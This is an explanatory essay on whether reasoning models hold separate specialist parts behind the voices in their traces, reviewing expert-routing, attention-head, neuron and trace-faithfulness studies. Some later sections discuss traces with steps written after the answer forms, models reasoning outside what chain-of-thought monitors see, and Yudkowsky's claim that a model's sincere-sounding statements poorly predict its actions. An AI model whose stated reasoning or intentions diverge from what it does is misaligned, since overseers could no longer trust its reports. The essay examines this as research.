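Removing A lowers the checking score by 45 points and the proposing score by only three, so A looks like a checker. But this interpretation depends on the effect of removing B, shown in the second row. If removing B had also lowered checking to 35% and spared proposing, the most likely explanation would be that any damage impairs checking. If removing A had lowered both scores to 35%, A would be something that all the work depends on. Psychologists use the same reasoning when they study brain injuries, and they call the pattern in which each injury impairs a different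 ability a double dissociation.

### Why an "expert" need not know a subject

Each layer of an ordinary language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that chooses *k* of them for each token. If x is the activity for that token, the output is

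y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the *k* chosen experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert *i* and g_i is the weight the router gives it. For example, suppose the router scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. It keeps the first two and converts their scores into weights of e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts do no work on this token.

The router learns to select experts as the rest of the network trains, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. Developers often add a penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts evenly. It selects experts separately for each token at each layer, so a comma in a chemistry problem may go to the same experts as a comma in a contract, while the words around it go to different ones.

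The experts chosen for a token also receive the same input, x. They can store different facts in their weights, but none of them receives information that the others don't.

### The same experts for law and biology

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether experts specialise by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an open model from the French company Mistral, reported no obvious sorting by topic and found that routing followed syntax more closely. Later that year, *OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reported that some experts in the fully open OLMoE model handled far more text from certain sources, such as code or scientific papers, than chance would predict.

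In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined OLMoE along with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token, then averaged the weights within each domain to find that domain's top experts.

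The overlap between two domains is the number of experts in both domains' lists of top experts divided by the number in either list. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts at a time, so 0.87 means two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random lists of eight would share one on average.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the most consistently high-ranking experts a "standing committee". Committees have one to five members per layer and receive up to 70.5% of the router's total weight. That maximum comes from a committee of four in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses six routed experts per token. It is only slightly more than the 67% that any four of the six would receive if the weights were equal. The paper also reports high Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality. However, if OLMoE used the same eight of its 64 experts for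 everything, in equal shares, its coefficient would already be 1 − 8/64 = 0.875, close to the measured 0.896. These results show that the router keeps choosing the same experts, not that a few of them dominate the rest.

Measuring at the last token may exaggerate even this, because multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and the router may be responding to that ending. This could also explain the conflict with the findings of OLMoE's developers, who counted tokens throughout the text and compared sources as different as code and prose.

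The committees also change with the type of text. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web pages in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and again found small committees. But across the 14 layers for which they list both, the exam and web committees share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six. This is more overlap than chance would produce, but too little for a single core that handles every kind of text.

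They suggest that the committee handles reasoning structure and grammar, while other experts hold subject knowledge. Their evidence is a case study in which words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" consistently went to committee members. Chemical symbols and financial terms went to many different experts depending on context, so even on this account no single expert handles chemistry.

They also ran a removal test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, masking one layer's committee at a time:

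| Committee masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The committee listed for layer 10 is a single expert. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the masked model had lost more than its knowledge of some subject and had probably stopped producing sensible answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random experts. The result looks like a general failure, and totals over all subjects cannot show whether one kind of work suffered more than another.

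### Experts associated with the start of reasoning

Other researchers have looked for experts that are tied to reasoning rather than to a subject. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which chooses eight of 256 experts at each layer, and Qwen3-235B. They measured how strongly each expert's activity coincides with the marker that opens a reasoning trace, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

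nPMI = log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log₂ p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of tokens that are the marker, p(y) is the share on which the expert is active, and p(x, y) is the share where both are true. Suppose the marker makes up one token in 10,000, and an expert is active on 1% of all tokens but on 80% of markers. The expert's score is log₂(80) / −log₂(0.00008) ≈ 0.46. An expert active on every marker but also on 90% of all tokens scores only 0.01.

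This measure therefore misses anything like a standing committee, whose members are active on a wide range of text. The two papers study opposite ends of the range from narrowly to broadly active experts, so both can be right. But they conflict in how they cite an earlier study of R1's routing by Olson and colleagues. One cites it as evidence of semantic specialisation, and the other as evidence that routing only weakly matches human categories.

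Wang, Chen and colleagues took each expert's score and subtracted its scores for the marker that closes the trace and for the word "Alternatively". The two highest-ranked experts for mathematics were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. Multiplying their weights by 64 raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 22 to 25 out of 30, while doing the same to two random experts lowered it to 20.

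The researchers had chosen the multiplier and the number of experts by trying 45 combinations on those same problems. On the 2025 AIME, a fairer test, the score rose from 19 to 22, but adding an instruction to the prompt without changing any experts produced the same score.

The researchers also identified a pair of experts for each science and tested every pair on every subject:

| Experts amplified in R1 | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
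|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics and physics (the same pair) | 83.3% | 89.5% | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Chemistry | 80.0% | 95.4% | 52.7% | 68.4% |
| Biology | 73.3% | 93.0% | 47.3% | 73.9% |

If these pairs were subject specialists, each would help most in its own subject, but only the mathematics pair does. The chemistry pair raises the mathematics score about twice as much as the chemistry score, and the physics and biology pairs lower the scores in their own subjects. Some of this is noise, since the biology percentages are consistent with a set of only 19 questions.

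Wang, Chen and colleagues amplified these experts but did not remove them, so they did not test whether R1 needs them to reason. They describe the "cognitive expert" as a hypothetical construct. Because they chose the experts by a formatting marker, it is also unclear whether the experts contribute to reasoning or only help to begin it.

### Attention heads that appear during training

The routing studies examined finished models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) instead traced which attention heads a model relies on at successive training checkpoints. They scored each connection between components by how much it affected the model's output when they swapped one prompt for another. The highest-scoring connections form a "circuit". They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

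Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning traces added many attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. About half had appeared by step 100. During GRPO training on the same mathematics collection, a few heads joined and left, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. Llama-3.2-1B fit this pattern less well, because many more heads joined its circuit after step 500 of GRPO.

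The method may partly measure style. The trained model's prompts included openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", while the original model's openings were more formal. A head could join the circuit because it helps the model continue in that chatty style. A circuit also includes only the top-scoring connections, so a head that counts as new may have done the same work in the original model but scored just below the cutoff.

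Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the output of about five to ten of them to zero. They did this in two distilled R1 models and compared the results with removing heads from the original model's circuit, or heads used for trivia questions:

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
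| Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| Original model's heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion parameters, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Reasoning heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| Original model's heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| Trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

The smaller model shows weak signs of the crossed pattern. Removing its reasoning heads hurts performance on the AIME more than removing the original model's heads does, while the reverse is true on GPQA and the AMC, an easier mathematics competition. But the AIME difference is only three problems out of 60, and the AIME and the AMC require much the same kind of work. The larger model doesn't show the pattern. Removing its reasoning heads raised its 2024 AIME score from 12 problems to 16, which is hard to reconcile with the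 idea that these heads do the reasoning.

Park and colleagues identified the attention heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on school mathematics, then changed the strength of those heads in the model as it was before GRPO. Strengthening them by 30% raised the model's score on MATH from 56 to 60, and halving their strength raised it from 56 to 63. These results are also puzzling, because if the heads did a distinct job that MATH requires, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

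Their most informative result for the specialist claim comes from Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. If long reasoning depended on dedicated heads, some heads should appear only when the user switches it on, but the researchers found none. The circuit for short answers used more heads, and the circuit for long reasoning largely overlapped with it.

### Why a sparse update is not a specialist

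Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a network's weights as they were, which can suggest that it builds a small new module inside the old model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after this training and calculated

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed / total number of weights)

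A weight counted as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the clearest large example of accuracy-only training, 86.0% of the weights did not change.

The remaining 14% of a 671-billion-parameter model is still about 94 billion weights, so it is "small" only as a proportion. Rounding may also hide some changes, because these models store weights in a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller adjustment is lost in rounding.

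The changed weights matter. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only those weights, and recovered almost exactly the same models. One of the retrained models scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original.

But this set of weights is not a separable part of the model. In the two models examined layer by layer, the changes were spread across nearly every layer and weight matrix. The changed weights also work only in combination with the unchanged ones. Restoring them to their old values would undo everything the training taught, not just one kind of work.

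The locations of the changed weights also do not seem specific to what a model is learning. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. The overlap exceeded chance even when the training data and the algorithm varied. Whether a model develops a specialist in checking, for example, should depend on whether training rewards checking.

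### Whether a neuron has one job

A neuron is a single unit within a feed-forward block, or within one expert, and it produces one number for each token. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image-recognition model was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

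In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the inside of neural networks, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the essay treats each side, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

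Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle in what neurons detect to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgements about how many weak activations to count and what to accept as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Under a broad enough definition of "related", almost any neuron counts as responding to a single thing.

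*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports broader objections from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

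In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gathered more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

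That sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. As models grow, individual neurons could be easy to describe while their combined effect becomes harder to follow.

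Experiments that switch neurons off matter more for the specialist claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Yet making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. This suggests that a disposition such as scepticism is also unlikely to depend on a single neuron.

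The functions found in these studies are also much narrower than a persona. They include detecting a phrase, recognising a place and, in one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, adding the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. If most neurons have such functions, one expert in a mixture-of-experts model contains a great many of them, which is another reason not to expect the expert to have a single character.

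Each component in a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, a shared running total for each token from which later components take their input. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks pack extra concepts into this stream and not into the neurons. If so, even neurons that each have a single function would take their input from a compressed mixture of everything computed so far.

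### Looking for the component behind a voice

None of these studies connects a voice in a reasoning trace to a component of the network. The closest result is from Wang, Chen and colleagues, who amplified their two mathematics experts and found that R1's score for underthinking, the habit of abandoning lines of thought too early, fell from 12.0 to 10.2 on the 2024 AIME. The experts can therefore influence how often R1 changes its approach. But they affect the style of the whole trace, and the researchers did not test whether one voice faded while another continued.

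Better tools may make such a search practical. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They trace which neurons cause a behaviour, so researchers can avoid training a second network and interpreting its features.

A direct test would start with reasoning traces in which people have marked which passages raise objections and which make proposals. Researchers would look for experts, heads or groups of neurons that are more active in one kind of passage than in the other, even when the vocabulary is the same. They would then switch those components off while the model reasons about new problems. If the objections stopped but the proposals continued, and switching off other components had the reverse effect, the model would have something like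 an internal critic.

DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be the most useful models for this experiment. Both are public and have the same architecture, so researchers could check whether the same components already separated objecting from proposing before the accuracy-only training began.

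## The argument from many voices to many specialists

No study has tied a voice to a component of the network, so the idea that reasoning models contain specialists depends mainly on an inference from the text:

1. Reasoning traces contain voices that differ in personality and expertise.
2. These voices help the model reach correct answers.
3. The text of a trace reflects the computation that produces the answer.
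4. The model is therefore best described as a set of specialists.

Kim and colleagues defend the first two claims and come close to the conclusion without stating it. They define a "society of thought" as text generation that simulates social exchange, which is a claim about text. They take no position on whether traces are discourse among simulated human groups or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. They consider the distinction unclear because some theories hold that individual minds develop by simulating conversation. Both options involve simulation, and neither requires separate parts in the network.

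But they also suggest that researchers could come to see language models as "collective reasoning architectures", and that R1 and QwQ "may already self-organize a productive heterogeneity of perspectives". A reader could easily take these phrases to describe how the network is built.

### Do the voices differ?

R1's traces contain proposals, doubts and checks, while V3's mostly proceed in one direction. This is good evidence for different voices if a voice is a passage that does a distinct job. Nobody has shown that these voices have personalities that recur from one trace to another, which a stricter definition would require.

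A conversation also needs some give and take, which Kim and colleagues measured with the Jaccard index:

J = traces containing both roles / traces containing either role

If 100 traces all give information and 30 of them also ask for it, J is 0.3. Nearly every trace gives information, so the index for asking and giving roughly equals the share of traces that ask. Kim and colleagues report that R1 scores 0.222 higher than V3 on this index and 0.189 higher on the index for positive and negative roles. The second figure and its confidence interval match those for the increase in asking alone, so they may have swapped the two results. Either way, the index for asking and giving adds little to the finding that R1 asks more questions, and it does not show whether a different voice answers them.

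### Do the voices help?

Models learned Countdown faster after fine-tuning on dialogues, and amplifying a conversational feature raised accuracy. Something that accompanies conversational text evidently helps, but it could be the checking and extra attempts, which a single narrator could also write.

Kim and colleagues draw on research in which human groups outperform individuals by pooling information and disagreeing. How much a second opinion helps depends on whether it repeats the mistakes of the first. If false alarms are ignored,

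chance of a wrong final answer = chance of an error × chance that the checker misses it

Suppose a proposer makes an error on 20% of problems. A checker that misses a fifth of those errors reduces the failure rate to 4%, but a checker with the same blind spots might miss four fifths of the errors, which would reduce the rate only to 16%. Two voices in a trace come from the same weights and training data, so they may well share blind spots. Nobody has measured how much their errors overlap, and we cannot infer the overlap from differences in tone or personality scores.

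### Does the text reflect the computation?

A trace could reflect the computation in two senses. Its words might influence the answer, or they might accurately report how the model reached it. The argument for specialists depends on the trace being an accurate report, but most experiments test whether it influences the answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how strongly written steps constrain what follows. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point it out and recover, or reach the right answer without mentioning it.

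| Model and test | Wrong answer | Explicit correction | Silent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, school mathematics | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, school mathematics | 5.1% | 10.9% | 83.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, exam questions | 2.7% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
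| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, hard reasoning tasks | 16.8% | 42.3% | 41.0% |

On school mathematics, Gemma almost always recovered from the error and hardly ever wrote an objection to it. So a model can recover from an error in its text without anything that resembles a second speaker. On harder tasks, Gemma followed the error more often, so the text had more influence on the answer.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error, but the kind of error has a larger effect in their own comparison. On multi-step arithmetic, the task they ranked as hardest, Gemma followed numerical errors 64.5% of the time but misleading statements in words only 18.6% of the time. In school mathematics, the two rates were 3.9% and 6.5%.

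The split between explicit correction and silent recovery also depends heavily on the judge model's instructions. When Jia and Mu reworded them, the share of recoveries that the judge labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed closely with each other and found that the original judge had counted too many explicit corrections. Any study that uses a judge model to count objections or voices could have the same problem.

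The results for the R1 model are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu inserted the errors into the solution that the model writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in its context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for the model's resistance to errors, but DeepSeek trained this distilled model by imitation.

Jia and Mu state that their method does not test whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this by estimating when the answer forms. They used the logit lens, which converts activity at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. At the end of each written step, they checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text and whether its logit-lens probability was above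 0.3, which they treated as a sign of internal commitment.

Suppose a trace has ten steps. The signal crosses the threshold at step 4, and the text first gives the answer at step 9. They agree on steps 1–3, when neither indicates the answer, and on steps 9–10, when both do, so agreement is 50%. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, average agreement was 61.9%.

The most common type of mismatch, at 58.0%, was a step during which the signal barely changed. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps" and interpret most of them as text the model writes after settling on an answer. Two interventions support this. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps harmed accuracy more. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The second result is weaker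 evidence because, if these steps tend to come late, cutting there also preserves more of the earlier reasoning.

Another problem with this interpretation is that the paper's main text defines confabulated steps only by a mismatch and a steady signal, so they could include steps where the answer has appeared in the text but the signal stays low. The paper also reports that 85% of these steps occurred without "premature convergence", in which the signal settles on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. That is surprising if early commitment explains most of these steps. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong one counts as uncommitted.

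Li and colleagues also compared three Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled models of the same sizes. Agreement was 0.5 points lower in the distilled model at 7 billion parameters, 5.6 points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one benchmark. Distillation from R1 therefore did not consistently make the text a better guide to when the answer formed.

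Three judge models also received traces without any information about internal activity. The judges agreed well (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they labeled 82% of the inspected cases as premature convergence instead of confabulated steps. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the network.

Puduppully and colleagues show that text can help a model even when it makes no sense to a reader. In addition to the swapped traces described earlier, they trained small models on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into a jumble of the same tokens. The models learned to write a similar jumble before continuing normally, and none of their traces passed the checker. These are the accuracies on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training:

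| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 98.8% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% |
| First 30% scrambled | 74.9% |
| First 50% scrambled | 42.9% |
| No trace, answer only | 24.7% |
| Traces from other problems | 19.9% |

With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model was still about three times as accurate as one trained without traces. The other sentences remained readable, and the scrambled ones still contained the relevant names and numbers, so the traces were still useful. A trace could therefore help without being a valid argument throughout. Traces from other problems were slightly worse than no traces.

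Another of their experiments is relevant to voices that a judge might call planners. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these puzzles calculate only the quantities needed to answer the question, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues retrained the model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. The share of its traces without unnecessary steps then fell from 99.9% to 40.2%.

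They also changed the question given to the original model while leaving the rest of the problem alone. The model then included more unnecessary steps, and 89–97% of the unneeded quantities were ones it would have needed to answer the old question. At least some of the apparent planning was therefore a habit that suited the way the training questions were posed. The form of R1's planning passages could similarly come from its training examples, although these small models, unlike R1, learned only by imitation.

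In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Together, these studies show that it is unsafe to treat a trace as a transcript of the model's computation, even though the words in the trace often affect the answer.

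None of them tested voices, but Jia and Mu's method would work well for this. Researchers could remove the objections from a half-finished trace, remove the same amount of other text from a copy, and let the model complete both. If accuracy fell much further without the objections than without the other text, the objections would be helping the model answer correctly. To learn whether the objections needed a separate speaker, researchers could attribute them to the narrator who made the mistake.

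### The novelist and the characters

A novelist who suspects a hole in the plot of her murder mystery might look for it by writing an argument between a detective and a sceptical sergeant. The two characters differ, and the sergeant's objections expose the hole. The dialogue also reflects her thinking, because she solved the problem by writing it. Her case meets every assumption of the argument for specialists, yet nobody would conclude that her brain contains a separate specialist for each character.

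The inference from many voices to many specialists is the weakest step in the argument, because it can be wrong even if the earlier claims are true. The claim that a model's reasoning text reflects its computation is the next weakest, because the evidence for it is partial and varies with the task.

A novelist has a memory and intentions apart from her characters, while a language model may have no such author behind the text. That difference would not give each character a separate part of the model. The novelist's brain has specialised regions, but the ones that handle language work on both the detective's lines and the sergeant's. Attention heads and neurons with narrow functions could likewise contribute to every voice in a trace.

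A better reply is that one network could take on specialised roles in turn. A carpenter working alone can build a chair and then inspect it, paying attention to different things each time. When a language model writes "Let me check that", it changes the context for every later token. The same weights then produce different activity, which might draw on an earlier line of arithmetic instead of the original question. The overlapping role directions in the polylogue study are compatible with this.

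This reply may well be right, but it supports the activity claim instead of the specialist claim. The checker would be a temporary state of the whole network, so the model would lack the separate, removable checker that the four tests for a specialist require.

The two roles would also be less independent than two people. A colleague knows only what the builder tells her, while a transformer's attention heads can use the internal activity stored for earlier tokens, including partial results the model never wrote out. The checking state could pick up the proposing state's mistakes along with its results.

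It would still be useful to distinguish roles if they changed what the model could do. Researchers could place the same flawed calculation in two contexts, one where the model has just started checking its work and one where it is still proposing a solution, and compare how often it notices the flaw. They could match the wording around the flaw and repeat the test in different subjects. A large and consistent difference would show that the role changes more than the tone.

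### What could lie behind the voices

At least three accounts of the model's internals fit the published results, and they make different predictions.

| Account | What happens inside | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned speech patterns | The model has learned that phrases such as "Wait" tend to lead to useful text | The phrases help just as much when one narrator uses them, and no activity tracks a particular speaker once the wording is matched |
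| Represented reasoners | The model represents several characters, much as it would for a story | A voice keeps its traits without its usual phrases, and changing its representation changes several of its habits together |
| Competing hypotheses | Several candidate answers or strategies are active, and the text presents them one after another | Rival answers are detectable before the text mentions them, and suppressing one removes the passages that defend it |

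The first account has the most direct support. Models learned to write "wait" mostly from training text, and many supposed reasoning features respond to individual words. The second is plausible because models can represent hundreds of characters when prompted to, but nobody has found such a representation behind a voice in an ordinary reasoning trace. Researchers could test the third by extending Li and colleagues' method to track several possible answers. More than one account could be true, perhaps at different points in the same trace.

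Kim and colleagues cite Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who described intelligence as the product of many interacting agents. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), these agents are simple processes with no mind of their own. If a language model worked this way, researchers would find many narrow components, none with a personality. Neurons that detect a phrase or a place fit this description much better than an internal sceptic does. Minsky's theory therefore supports the idea of many parts but gives no reason to expect many personas.

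Kim and colleagues also draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue in *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others, and that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. A language model didn't evolve this way, but it learned from text written by people who did. If it picked up the same bias, it should find more errors in a calculation that the text attributes to another speaker than in the same calculation presented as its own. Separate voices would then be useful even if none of them had specialist expertise.

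Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the persona selection model in 2026. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. For a model with assistant training, this suggests that the voices in a reasoning trace are one character thinking aloud. They should share the assistant's values and habits, and changing its character should affect both the passages that propose ideas and those that object to them. The theory applies less directly to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no separate stage of assistant training, though a reward for correct answers could still favour some of the problem-solvers that the base model can imitate.

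Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, divides models differently, into a part that talks to users and a part that writes code or prose. From his experience with that summer's leading models, he concludes that the talking part, which apologises for failing to follow instructions, does not control the part that does the writing. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably believed the reassurances he passed on and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began.

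This view predicts that a model's sincere-sounding statements about its intentions will be a poor guide to its actions, and that training it to converse more agreeably may leave its work unchanged. It does not predict that a detective and a sergeant will appear within one trace. Yudkowsky also describes the ambassador as one "execution path" through Germany, and two paths through a network can share most of their components. The comparison is looser for access to information, because Berlin withheld information from Schulenburg, while a model that talks about code in its context can read that code. If the model's account is wrong, the cause may be how it uses the information rather than a lack of access.

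*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that researchers need concepts that better match how training works. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that particular contexts can activate and that influences what the model does. A pattern has more influence if the model's actions would change more without it, and selection during training can increase or reduce that influence. In Countdown, one such pattern might compare each result with the target.

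On this view, checking, doubting and changing approach need not belong to the same character, so training could strengthen one and weaken another. In Kim and colleagues' training run, for example, conflicts kept increasing after perspective shifts had begun to decline. Separate patterns would explain this more easily than two personas that each grow stronger as a whole. But the definition is broad enough to include a persona, which would be a large pattern that produces several habits. To rule out a persona, researchers would have to identify the computations behind checking and doubting and show that they can change one without changing the other.
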